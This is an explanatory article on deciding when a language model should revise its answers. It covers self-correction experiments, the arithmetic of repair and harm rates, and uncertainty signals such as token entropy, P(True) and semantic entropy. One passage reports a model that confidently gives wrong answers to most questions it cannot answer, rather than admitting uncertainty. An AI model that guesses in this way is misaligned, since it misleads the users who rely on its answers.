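# Using a language model's internal uncertainty to decide when it should revise an answer

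## Why a model needs help deciding when to revise

In self-correction, a large language model reviews its initial answer and writes a revised one. Revision can fix a mistake, but it can also replace a right answer with a wrong one, and in many experiments the harm has equalled or outweighed the benefit. A system that could tell beforehand which answers were doubtful would revise only those. The rule that decides when to revise is called a revision trigger, or gate. Its possible inputs include measurements from the model itself, such as the probabilities it assigns to words, how much its answers vary over several runs, and the state of its internal layers.

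### How a model writes an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary and converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. It picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until it picks a token that marks the end.

A language model processes text through many layers, often dozens, to produce logits. At each token position, every layer computes a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called the hidden state for that layer and position, and passes it to the next layer. The model computes the next token's logits from the top layer's hidden state at the last position, and much of what the other hidden states encode may never appear in the text.

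The conversion from logits to probabilities has one adjustable setting, the temperature T. If y_i is the logit of token i, its probability is

p_i = exp(y_i / T) / Σ_k exp(y_k / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose only three tokens are in play, with logits 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1 their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At T = 0.5 they are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, and as T approaches zero the first token takes everything. Always taking the most probable token is greedy decoding; drawing at random according to the probabilities is sampling. Greedy decoding ought to give the same answer to the same question every time. Hosted models do not always oblige: Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, saw GPT-4's answers vary a good deal even at temperature zero.

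A language model revises an answer by the same process that produced it. The question, the initial answer and an instruction such as "review your answer" become one input, and the model generates the critique as a continuation of that text. It has no separate mechanism for checking. Because the initial answer is part of the input, it influences every token that follows, whether it is right or wrong.

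### What happened when researchers asked models to look again

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, distinguished intrinsic self-correction from correction with external feedback, a distinction that research on the subject still relies on. In intrinsic self-correction, the model revises using only its own capabilities. External feedback is something the model did not produce alone, such as a person's comment, another model's verdict, a retrieved document or the result of running code. Earlier papers had reported large gains from self-correction, but Huang and colleagues traced several of them to a concealed form of external feedback. The experimenters had checked the model's initial answer against the answer key and had the model try again only if the answer was wrong.

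Huang and colleagues ran the procedure with and without the answer key. They asked each model to answer a question, review its answer, and then answer again in light of the review, for at most two rounds. The tests included GSM8K (grade-school mathematics problems) and CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday life). The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Model and test | Initial answers | Revised, with the answer key | Revised twice, without the key |
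|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

The GPT-4 rows without the answer key cover 200 questions each, so its drop in accuracy on GSM8K amounts to 13 questions. The GPT-3.5 rows use the full test sets. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its initial answer about three times in four, and when it did change an answer, it more often replaced a right answer with a wrong one than the reverse. On CommonSenseQA, the wrong options tend to look somewhat relevant, and asking the model to find fault with its answer pushed it towards them.

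The answer key acted as a perfect revision trigger. It never sent a correct answer back for revision, so revision could not turn a right answer wrong, and any repair the model made raised its accuracy. Random guessing could produce some of that gain, though. CommonSenseQA offers five options, and a program that picked at random among the untried ones each time the key rejected an answer would improve from 75.8% to about 87.9% in two rounds, most of the way to GPT-3.5's 89.7%. Guessing is a less likely explanation for the GSM8K gain, because a random number seldom solves a word problem.

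In their survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found the same fault across the literature. They concluded that no major work had shown successful correction in general tasks when the feedback came from prompting the model itself and the comparison was fair. Some experiments had used the correct answers. Others had started from needlessly weak prompts, so the revision step supplied instructions that belonged in the original request. The exceptions were tasks in which checking is much easier than answering. For instance, a model can check a list of politicians born in New York one name at a time. Correction also worked with reliable external tools, and after fine-tuning (further training) on large sets of examples, often more than 100,000. Kamoi and colleagues identified feedback as the bottleneck, because models could use good criticism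 of their answers but could not reliably produce it.

Liu and colleagues disputed the pessimism about self-correction, blaming biased wording and non-zero temperature for much of the damage. In one of their examples, a model correctly placed a snake in tall grass in a field, then moved it to a tropical forest when told to find problems with the answer. With neutral wording and greedy decoding, GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA rose from 75.92% to between 76.00% and 76.49% when it reasoned step by step from the start. This addresses the collapse in the table above, but it is weak evidence that the model can correct itself, since a model that never changed an answer would have scored 75.92%.

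### Training, reasoning models and the state of things in 2026

Training might teach a model when to revise if prompting does not. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) first tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on competition mathematics, where its accuracy fell from 52.6% on the first attempt to 41.4% on the second. The second attempt corrected wrong answers on 4.6% of all problems and spoiled right answers on 15.8%. Fine-tuning on pairs of wrong and corrected solutions reduced the spoiled answers to 3.6% but barely increased the corrections. When the researchers added examples of correct answers that should stay as they were, the model stopped changing its answers, and accuracy was 55.0% on both attempts. Their own method, SCoRe, rewards improvement from the first attempt to the second. With it, accuracy rose by roughly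 4.4 points between attempts, which is 15.6 points better than the base model's 11.2-point drop. SCoRe needs an answer checker only during training.

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, seemed to review their work as part of the first attempt, and they can recover from some errors. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) planted mistakes, such as a shifted decimal point, in models' partly written solutions and let the models continue. On GSM8K, the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 dropped only from 96.4% to 89.3%, while Llama 3.3 70B, which is not trained as a reasoning model, dropped from 96.4% to 43.1%. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that planted mistakes may be easier to spot than a model's natural errors.

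Reflection seems to help less when the model's working has not been altered. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 solutions from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems, found every candidate answer in each solution, and compared each candidate with the next. Over 90% of the reflections between candidates left the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. The text after the first candidate used between 16.8% and 47.8% of the tokens and added between 1.4 and 3.5 points of accuracy. The models also reflected more on the easy problems than on the hard ones, where errors were more common.

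The newest results are more favorable to unaided revision, but they also give a stronger reason to select which answers to revise than earlier failures did. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models and found that, pooled across models, revision raised scores on every benchmark. The gains were largest on satisfiability problems, which ask for true-or-false values that make a logical formula true, and where a model can check a proposed solution line by line. On these problems, revision changed at most 2.1% of all answers from right to wrong. On other benchmarks that share reached as much as 13.25%, for Claude Haiku 4.5 on multiple-choice reasoning questions, while 12.75% changed from wrong to right. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected 10.56% of answers and spoiled 9.32%, so its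 overall accuracy rose by little more than a point. A good trigger for revision could have kept many of those corrections while avoiding most of the losses.

The text of an answer also doesn't reliably show whether the answer is doubtful. In November 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, at its highest effort setting, had a "hallucination rate" of 59% on factual questions across many topics. The firm's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page defines this rate as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. So of the questions Astra failed to get right, it answered 59% wrongly and gave a partial answer or none to the rest. Although Astra ranks second on the firm's general index, it still guesses more often than not when it doesn't know the answer.

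### Signals between self-critique and outside evidence

Three kinds of signal might reveal such guesses. Token probabilities show how likely the model considered the words it wrote. Semantic entropy measures how much several sampled answers to the same question differ in meaning. A probe is a small classifier that predicts whether a new answer is correct, after training on the model's hidden states for answers already marked right or wrong.

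All three signals fall between asking a model to criticise itself and giving it outside evidence, but they add no new evidence about the question. If a model has firmly learned the wrong date for a treaty, its token probabilities will be high and its repeated answers will agree, and neither will reveal the right date. In this respect the signals belong with intrinsic self-correction, which is where Kamoi and colleagues put methods that evaluate a model's confidence.

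Internal signals can be used to decide when to revise without asking the model to critique its answer. Asking for a review changes the input, and Liu's snake example shows how the wording of that request can shift the answer. Reading a probability or a hidden state leaves the initial answer unchanged unless the signal triggers a revision. Huang and colleagues showed that models judge their own reasoning badly when asked to do so in words. The case for internal signals depends on whether they separate right answers from wrong ones better than these verbal judgments do, which the experiments leave open.

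A probe depends on information from outside the model more than the other two do, because somebody had to mark the answers it was trained on as right or wrong. That information covers only what this model's hidden states look like when it errs, and nothing about the new question. Kamoi and colleagues count fine-tuning as additional information for the same reason, and hold that a fair test should let the initial answers benefit from it too. By that standard, a probe should be compared with other uses of the same labels, such as training the model to give better initial answers.

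The system uses each of these signals only to decide whether to revise. Unless it brings in help, the same model writes the revision, and the second attempt can fail just as the first did, even when the answer did need revising.

The signals a person can read depend on what the provider exposes. Anyone who can send questions and receive text can sample several answers and compare their meanings, though this takes several runs per question. Some commercial interfaces also return the probability of each chosen token and a few likely alternatives, while others return only text. Silver and colleagues, who used hosted interfaces, could not observe token probabilities at the critical points in the reasoning, even though the models' weights were public. Reading hidden states requires control of the computation, which in practice means running an open-weight model on one's own machines or being the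 company that built the model. A business that rents a closed model through a text interface therefore cannot fit a probe to its hidden states.

### Ranking and calibration

Researchers grade such signals in two ways, and a signal can do well on one and badly on the other.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the signal ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. For example, if three right answers have confidence scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong answers have scores of 0.7 and 0.3, there are six pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher score in every pair except 0.6 against 0.7, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

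Calibration measures how closely a model's confidence scores match the share of its answers that are right. If a model assigns a confidence of 0.8 to 100 answers and 80 of them are right, it is well calibrated at that level; if 55 are right, it is overconfident. Halving every score in the example above would ruin the calibration but leave the AUROC at 0.83, because the order would not change. A model that gets 70% of its answers right and assigns 0.7 to every one of them is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5, so a trigger cannot use the scores to choose which answers to revise.

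A score used to trigger revision must first rank wrong answers as more uncertain than correct ones. If it does, a developer can find a workable threshold with a few hundred marked answers, even if the score is badly calibrated. Calibration starts to matter when the threshold has to carry over to a new subject or model with no marked answers, since a cut-off of 0.6 may then catch a quite different share of the mistakes.

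## When revising pays: the arithmetic of repair and harm

The choice of threshold depends on how revision affects right and wrong answers. Revision changes accuracy only when it turns a right answer wrong (a harm) or a wrong answer right (a repair).

Meta's open-weight model Llama-3.1-70B answered the 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages in BoolQ and then revised every answer. The counts come from *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026), a study of 29 models.

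| | Right after revision | Wrong after revision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 2,762 | 159 | 2,921 |
| Wrong at first | 122 | 227 | 349 |

Initial accuracy was 2,921 of 3,270, or 89.3%. Revision repaired 122 answers and harmed 159, a net loss of 37 correct answers, or 1.1 percentage points.

The repair rate r was 122/349, or 35.0%, and the harm rate h was 159/2,921, or 5.4%. Llama was more than six times as likely to fix a given wrong answer as to spoil a given right one. It lost accuracy anyway, because it had over eight times as many right answers to spoil. If a is the initial accuracy, a share 1 − a of the answers starts wrong and revision repairs a fraction r of them, while a share a starts right and revision harms a fraction h. So

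change in accuracy = (1 − a) × r − a × h

For Llama this is 0.107 × 0.350 − 0.893 × 0.054, or about −0.011.

Revision raises accuracy only if r/h is greater than a/(1 − a), which rises steeply as accuracy increases. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) points out that the repair rate must be more than 3 times the harm rate at 75% accuracy and more than 19 times at 95%. At 95%, a harm rate above 1/19 (about 5.3%) lowers accuracy even if the model repairs every mistake. With Llama's repair and harm rates, a model that started at 75% would gain 4.7 points, and one that started at 95% would lose 3.4.

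Accuracy before and after revision is not enough to determine the repair and harm rates. Reitich reexamined the experiment in which Huang and colleagues had GPT-4 review 200 GSM8K answers. After the first round, the number of right answers fell from 191 to 183. That drop is consistent with no repairs and 8 harms, 9 repairs and 17 harms, or anything between, so the repair rate could have been anywhere from 0% to 100%. Setting a trigger for revision therefore requires recording whether each answer was right before and after revision.

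### The break-even probability

The same reasoning works for a single answer. Suppose an answer has probability p of being right. Revising it brings a (1 − p) × r chance of a repair and a p × h chance of a harm, so revision pays on average when

p < r / (r + h)

For Llama on BoolQ, the break-even value is 0.350/(0.350 + 0.054), or about 0.87, so even an answer that is 80% likely to be right is worth revising. Among 100 such answers, revision would repair about 7 of the 20 wrong ones and harm about 4 of the 80 right ones. On average, Llama's answers had a 0.893 probability of being right, just above the break-even value, which is why revising all of them slightly lowered accuracy.

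Other procedures have very different break-even values. Kumar and colleagues' figures for Gemini 1.5 Flash before they trained it imply a repair rate of about 10% and a harm rate of 30%. The break-even value is then about 0.24, so a trigger should prompt revision only when an answer is at least three-quarters likely to be wrong.

The rule needs calibrated probabilities because it treats p as the chance that the answer is right. It also assumes that r and h are the same at every level of p, which is doubtful. A right answer that the model barely preferred is presumably easier to overturn than one it gave a high probability. An uncertain wrong answer might be easier to repair, because the right answer was a close second, or harder, because the model can't answer the question. If the rates vary, the test becomes (1 − p) × r(p) > p × h(p), and the least certain answers may not be the best ones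 to revise. For example, an answer with p = 0.6 is far below 0.87, but if answers of its kind have a repair rate of 20% and a harm rate of 30%, revising them loses an average of 0.10 right answers per revision. Avoiding such cases requires predicting r and h for each answer, which is harder than predicting whether the answer is right.

Reitich measured how inaccurate predictions from a single pair of repair and harm rates can be. Mistral, a small open-weight model, answered arithmetic problems with one to five levels of nesting, then answered them again after being shown a worked solution from Llama 3.2. Although this help came from another model, the same arithmetic applies. Rates fitted on two batches of problems predicted accuracy on a third to within 0.8 points on average when the mix of levels stayed the same. When the test contained only one level, the average error rose to 7.1 points.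 Fitting separate rates for each level reduced it to about 3.8.

### What a gate has to achieve

Let H be a gate's hit rate, the share of wrong answers it flags for revision, and F its false-alarm rate, the share of right answers it flags. If flagging is independent of whether the revision succeeds, then

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × H × r − a × F × h

Suppose a gate flags 70% of Llama's wrong answers and 20% of its right ones. It sends about 829 answers, or 25%, to revision. This keeps about 85 of the 122 repairs and allows about 32 of the 159 harms, for a net gain of about 54 answers, or 1.6 points. Revising every answer lost 1.1 points. Even a perfect gate, with H = 1 and F = 0, would gain only 3.7 points, because 227 wrong answers stay wrong after revision.

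To beat keeping every initial answer, a gate needs

H / F > (a × h) / ((1 − a) × r)

The right-hand side is the number of harms divided by the number of repairs when the model revises everything, here 159/122, or 1.3. This is a low bar: a gate that flags 20% of right answers clears it by flagging a little over 26% of wrong ones. The gate should also beat revising everything, which means that it must prevent more harms than it forgoes repairs:

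(1 − H) / (1 − F) < (a × h) / ((1 − a) × r)

Llama's gate easily meets the condition, with 0.375 on the left-hand side and 1.3 on the right. Where revision already helps on average, the right-hand side is below 1, and a mediocre gate can lose more correct answers by blocking repairs than it saves by preventing harm.

The calculation's weak point is its assumption that flagged answers respond to revision the same way as the rest. A gate driven by uncertainty flags answers the model is unsure of, and these may respond differently. If revision repaired 25% of the flagged wrong answers and harmed 12% of the flagged right ones, the same gate, with the same hit and false-alarm rates, would produce 61 repairs and 70 harms, and the 1.6-point gain would become a 0.3-point loss.

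A correct alarm does not guarantee a better answer either. Changing a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question makes it right, but on most tasks the model can replace one wrong answer with another. *Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) analysed six experiments with intrinsic self-correction on mathematics and graduate-level science questions, and found that between 65% and 89% of the changed answers were wrong. Wrong-to-wrong changes use extra compute without affecting accuracy.

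The calculation so far treats a harm as exactly cancelling a repair and computation as free. Zhang gives a more general formula with a price λ for each harm and a price η for computation, both measured in repairs. If every revision costs the same, the rule for a single answer becomes

p < (r − η) / (r + λ × h)

If losing a right answer is twice as bad as gaining one is good (λ = 2), Llama's break-even value falls from 0.87 to 0.76. At λ = 5 it is 0.56. An operator willing to run 50 revisions to gain one right answer has η = 0.02, which, with λ = 2, lowers the break-even value to 0.72. With these values of λ and η, the example gate's 1.6-point gain is worth only about 0.2 points, and revising every answer is equivalent to losing 8 points. If η is as large as r, no answer is worth revising.

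### How much the two rates differ between models

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, measured the repair and harm rates of 11 models by asking them each question a second time. They call the share of right answers that survive revision the Confidence Level (1 − h) and the repair rate (r) the Critique Score. "Confidence" here means keeping right answers and isn't measured from the model's probabilities. Accuracy after revision is a × (1 − h) + (1 − a) × r, which is the accuracy formula rearranged. The table gives some of their results as percentages, with the break-even value calculated from their rates. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects.

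| Model and test | Initial accuracy | Repair rate | Harm rate | Break-even | Revised accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 71.0 | 44.9 | 8.3 | 84 | 78.1 |
| DeepSeek 7B, GSM8K | 61.2 | 5.6 | 4.1 | 58 | 60.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, GSM8K | 95.7 | 7.5 | 0.1 | 99 | 95.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, GSM8K | 93.6 | 23.9 | 3.2 | 88 | 92.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, MMLU | 84.3 | 49.6 | 11.6 | 81 | 82.3 |

GPT-4 Turbo repaired half of its wrong MMLU answers but still lost two points overall. Qwen2.5 72B repaired only about one in 13 of its wrong answers on GSM8K but gained slightly overall, because it almost never changed a right answer. For Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, a gate could reduce the benefit of revision. Revising every answer gained 7.1 points, while a gate that flagged 60% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones would gain about 6.6, again assuming independence.

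Changing the prompt raised or lowered both rates together. Averaged over GSM8K, MMLU and BoolQ, asking again gave Llama 3 8B a repair rate of 29.3% and a harm rate of 9.1%. A prompt that stressed confidence lowered these to 14.6% and 3.8%, and one that pushed the model to find errors raised them to 48.7% and 32.2%. Yang and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off that prompting can hardly avoid, although fine-tuning on examples of keeping right answers and fixing wrong ones improved both rates.

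The trade-off matters less when a trigger selects which answers to revise. On these averages, the fault-finding prompt has a higher expected gain than re-asking when p is below about 0.46, and a lower one above that. A harsh prompt may therefore be a good choice for answers that are probably wrong, even though it is a poor one when used on every answer, so it makes sense to choose the prompt and the threshold together.

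Other material in the input can also cause harm, so a harm rate measured for one procedure is a poor guide to the rate for another. Reitich had Llama 3.2 revise 357 of its own programs that already passed their tests, and it broke 28. When the input also contained material written by Mistral, it broke 100.

### Do stronger models repair fewer of their mistakes?

An accurate model has more correct answers that revision could make wrong, even if its repair and harm rates are the same as other models'. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, proposed that the repair rate also falls as models improve. Li gave three models 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems, collected the wrong answers, and asked each model to check its solution and correct any errors.

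| Model | Initial accuracy | Mistakes | Repaired | 95% interval for the repair rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 30 | 5 (16.7%) | 6–35% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.4% | 168 | 45 (26.8%) | 20–34% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 148 | 43 (29.1%) | 22–37% |

Li's explanation is that stronger models make fewer but "deeper" errors. A model that reworks a problem tends to correct a slip in arithmetic but is likely to repeat a misreading. Calculation errors made up 62% of GPT-3.5's mistakes and 22% of DeepSeek's. The rest of DeepSeek's mistakes were in the set-up or the logic.

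The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The intervals overlap widely, and three more repairs would have brought DeepSeek level with GPT-3.5. The models also classified their own errors, which is a concern because Claude 3 Haiku recognised only 10% of its wrong solutions as wrong. Li retested only wrong answers, so the experiment has no harm rates and cannot show whether revision would have produced a net gain for any of the three models.

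The larger set of measurements from Yang and colleagues is also inconclusive. They tested a weaker and a stronger model from each of four families. On GSM8K, the stronger model repaired a smaller share of its mistakes in three families (DeepSeek, Qwen and GPT), as Li would predict. On MMLU, it repaired a larger share in three (Llama, DeepSeek and GPT), with GPT-4 Turbo repairing 49.6% and GPT-3.5 Turbo 20.5%. It is unclear what "depth" is, but it seems to depend on the task at least as much as on the model's strength.

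Li also found that Claude 3 Haiku repaired 29% of its mistakes though it recognised only 10%, while GPT-3.5 recognised 82% and repaired 27%. This matters for triggers because the rate at which a model recognises its mistakes can be well above or below the rate at which it repairs them.

### Revising more than once

When a system revises an answer repeatedly, the effects of small rates of repair and harm add up. Liu and Meng (2026) model this as a two-state Markov process in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*. In each round, a right answer becomes wrong with probability h and a wrong answer becomes right with probability r, regardless of the answer's earlier history. Their rule is to continue only while r/h exceeds a/(1 − a), where a is now the current accuracy. Reitich independently derived the same boundary.

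Liu and Meng tested seven models on GSM8K, the harder MATH problems and StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning. The models that did not lose accuracy all had harm rates below 0.5%. Accuracy rose by 3.4 points for o3-mini and 0.6 for Claude Opus 4.6, and did not change for o4-mini. GPT-5 was among the models that lost accuracy. To check that harm was the cause, Liu and Meng changed the prompt so that the model verified its answer first. GPT-4o-mini's harm rate fell from 2% to 0%, and it gained 0.2 points instead of losing 6.2. The new prompt prevented harm but produced almost no repairs, and Liu and Meng suspect that better repair needs training.

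The 0.5% line suits very accurate models but is not a general law. At 95% accuracy, a model with a harm rate of 0.5% needs a repair rate of 9.5% to break even. Llama 3 8B gained its 7 points on GSM8K despite a harm rate of 8.3%. Liu and Meng also tried a stopping method that relied on the model's stated confidence. It stopped the harmful revisions, but asking the model for its confidence lowered accuracy by 3.8 points. A signal read directly from the model's computation might avoid that loss.

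Where does repeated revision end up? Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, worked this out for constant rates. After t rounds the accuracy is

a_t = L − (1 − r − h)^t × (L − a_0), with L = r / (r + h)

The limit L equals the break-even probability, because repairs and harms balance at that accuracy. Yang and colleagues call L an upper bound, but revision lowers a model's accuracy towards L if it starts above it. Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ, for example, would fall from 89.3% to 88.2% after one round and 87.5% after two, then drift towards its limit of 86.5%. They tested the formula on eight models and eight datasets, and a curve computed from one round of revision closely matched the measured accuracy over five rounds.

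Constant rates are less plausible when some mistakes are much harder to fix than others, because the easy ones tend to be fixed first. At a steady 16.7% a round, DeepSeek in Li's experiment would have fixed 42% of its mistakes in three rounds. When Li ran up to three rounds of checking and re-solving, it fixed 20% and stopped improving after the first round, though this test covered only 30 mistakes and used a somewhat different procedure. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, which follows GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as they repair their own programs, also attributes recovery overwhelmingly to the task. Reitich tested the Markov assumption on a chain of two different operations, comparing the transition rates predicted from the separate steps with those observed across both. The gap averaged 2 to 6 percentage points and was at most 13 in any group of problems.

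The assumption of constant repair and harm rates matters a lot when a gate is used repeatedly. With the gate that flags 70% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, Llama's effective rates on BoolQ become 24.5% for repair and 1.1% for harm. Accuracy is 91.0% after one round, and the formula gives 95.7% in the long run. Reaching the long-run figure would require the gate to catch 70% of the remaining mistakes in every round, including those it had already missed. But an answer that the gate doesn't flag stays the same, so a fixed signal gives it the same score in the next round, and the gate misses it again.

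## Reading uncertainty from token probabilities and sampled answers

A gate needs a score for every initial answer. The scores that take the least compute use probabilities the model already produces as it writes, while those that take more require running the model again.

### Scoring one answer from its token probabilities

On a multiple-choice question, the answer can be a single token, the letter of an option. The system reads the probability p_k of each letter k, rescales these so that they add up to 1, and takes the largest as the model's confidence:

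p_top = max_k p_k

If this number is well calibrated, it can serve directly as p in the break-even rule, p < r / (r + h). Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that a 52-billion-parameter model was close to calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions, provided the prompt listed the lettered options. Replacing one option with "none of the above" harmed accuracy and calibration. Models trained further on human preferences, as chat models usually are, looked badly calibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected this on three tests.

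An answer in free text has many tokens, and its probability is the product of theirs. That product shrinks as the answer grows. If the model gives every token a probability of 0.8, a two-token answer has a probability of 0.64 and a ten-token answer 0.11, though the model was equally sure at each step. Length normalisation removes this effect by averaging the logarithms. For an answer with tokens y_1 to y_L to a question x,

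average log-probability = (1/L) × Σ_l log p(y_l | x, y_1 … y_(l−1))

Both answers then score −0.22. (Perplexity, which many comparisons use, is the exponential of minus this average, here 1.25.) Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, point out that normalising for length assumes long answers are no more uncertain than short ones. A long reply to a question that needs only a word or two may itself be a sign of uncertainty. In their tests, normalisation had a large effect on CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a passage, and none on TriviaQA, where answers are very short.

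The log-probability covers only the tokens the model chose. Token entropy covers the alternatives too. At position l it is

H_l = −Σ_v p_l(v) × log p_l(v)

where the sum runs over the vocabulary and natural logarithms give a result in nats. If four tokens have probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.7 × 0.357 + 3 × 0.1 × 2.303, or about 0.94 nats. Four equally likely tokens would give 1.39, and a certain token 0. With probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the entropy is only 0.61, even though the top probability is the same, because a single rival holds all the rest.

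To decide whether an answer needs revision, a system has to reduce the answer's token entropies to one number. The usual choices are the mean, the peak (the largest H_l) and the sharpest rise (the largest H_l − H_(l−1)). Suppose a five-token answer ends in a date, and its entropies are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 1.5. The mean is 0.4, the peak 1.5 and the sharpest rise 1.4. If the model goes on to write 15 routine tokens at 0.1 each, the mean falls to about 0.18 while the other two do not change. A long answer can therefore have a low mean even when the model was very uncertain about one name or number. The peak reflects that uncertainty, but it also rises when the model is choosing between two harmless phrasings. The sharpest rise distinguishes a sudden jump from text that is uncertain throughout, which makes it useful for systems that monitor an answer as the model writes it.

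Entropy depends strongly on the sampling temperature, T. Three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0 have an entropy of 0.83 nats at T = 1 but 0.0005 at T = 0.1, a common setting for factual answers. Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs*, measured the effect on 12 open-weight models that answer questions about images. On short answers, peak entropy detected errors with an AUROC of 0.62 when measured on the answer itself, generated at T = 0.1, and 0.75 when measured on a second answer, generated at T = 1 solely for this measurement. Rescaling the first run's logits would not reproduce the second run, because a different token at any step changes every distribution after it.

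### Asking the model about its own answer

Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(True), which expresses a model's assessment of its own answer as a probability. The system puts the question and the model's answer into a new prompt, asks whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false, and divides the probability of A by the combined probability of A and B. If an interface doesn't provide token probabilities, the system can ask several times and count how often the model replies "True". *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) also includes this variant.

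Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) tended to sit near 50% and was poorly calibrated. Adding 20 examples with known verdicts mostly improved calibration, not the ranking of correct answers above incorrect ones. Kadavath and colleagues also showed the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them, which helped considerably on short-answer tasks but less on GSM8K and programming, where answers are long. With these aids, answers that the 52-billion-parameter model rated above 50% were right far more often than its answers overall. The models were worse at judging their own answers than answers written by people, perhaps because a model's samples are already plausible by its own standards.

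An even simpler method is to have the model state its confidence as a number, but small models do this badly. In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B for the probability that its answer was wrong, using questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions (real queries to Google). The stated probabilities separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.52, barely better than guessing. The AUROC was 0.66 when the model reasoned about its uncertainty first.

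They then trained the model to do better. For each training question they sampled several answers and measured how widely their meanings spread, giving a score s. They converted s to a probability of error by Platt scaling,

p(error) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(A × s + B)))

with A and B fitted on answers already marked right or wrong, and rewarded the model for stating a number close to the result. The AUROC rose to 0.82. The typical gap between stated and actual error rates fell from 42 percentage points to 7, and on GSM8K, which was not in the training data, from 32 to 3. Rewarding the model directly for matching the marks ranked answers about equally well (0.83), but left a gap of 33 points on GSM8K. The model stated its confidence only after finishing the answer, so the request could not disturb the answer as it did in Liu and Meng's experiment.

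Platt scaling can also convert the other signals into probabilities. For example, a developer who wants to compare an entropy of 0.9 nats with a break-even probability first has to fit a conversion of this kind on answers marked right or wrong.

### From wordings to meanings

Entropy over words overstates a model's uncertainty when it can word the same answer in several ways. Kuhn and colleagues give the example of a model that answers "What is the capital of France?" with "Paris" (probability 0.5), "It's Paris" (0.4) or "London" (0.1). The entropy over these three answers is 0.94 nats, the same as if the second answer were "Rome". But the model puts 90% of its probability on Paris. Adding the two Paris probabilities before computing the entropy reduces it to 0.33 nats.

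Token entropy has the same fault, starting with the first token, where the model is split between "Paris" and "It". Longer answers contain more of these choices between words, and most of them don't affect whether the answer is right.

Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues proposed, instead measures disagreement between the meanings of answers. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues refined it in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (*Nature*, 2024). The system first samples several answers to the same question, usually ten, at a temperature high enough for them to differ. In the *Nature* experiments, the researchers sampled these answers at T = 1 and judged whether a separate answer, generated at T = 0.1, was right or wrong.

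Next, the system groups answers by two-way entailment, meaning that each implies the other in the context of the question. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" pass this test. "He died in Rome in 1998" implies "He died in 1998", but not the reverse, so those two go into separate groups. The system compares each new answer with one member of every existing group and starts a new group if none matches. A second language model judges entailment. Kuhn and colleagues used a small one trained for the purpose, which agreed with their own labels in 92.7% of cases on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA. Farquhar and colleagues chose GPT-3.5.

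Finally, the system computes the entropy over groups:

SE = −Σ_i P(C_i) × log P(C_i)

P(C_i) is the share of group i. If the system has access to token probabilities, it adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group and rescales the totals to sum to 1. Otherwise, it divides the number of answers in each group by the total number of answers. For example, counting ten answers that fall into groups of 6, 3 and 1 gives shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the semantic entropy is 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23, or about 0.90 nats. With ten answers, the entropy ranges from 0 when they all have the same meaning to 2.30 when they all have different meanings. Farquhar and colleagues found that counting works about as well as using the probabilities.

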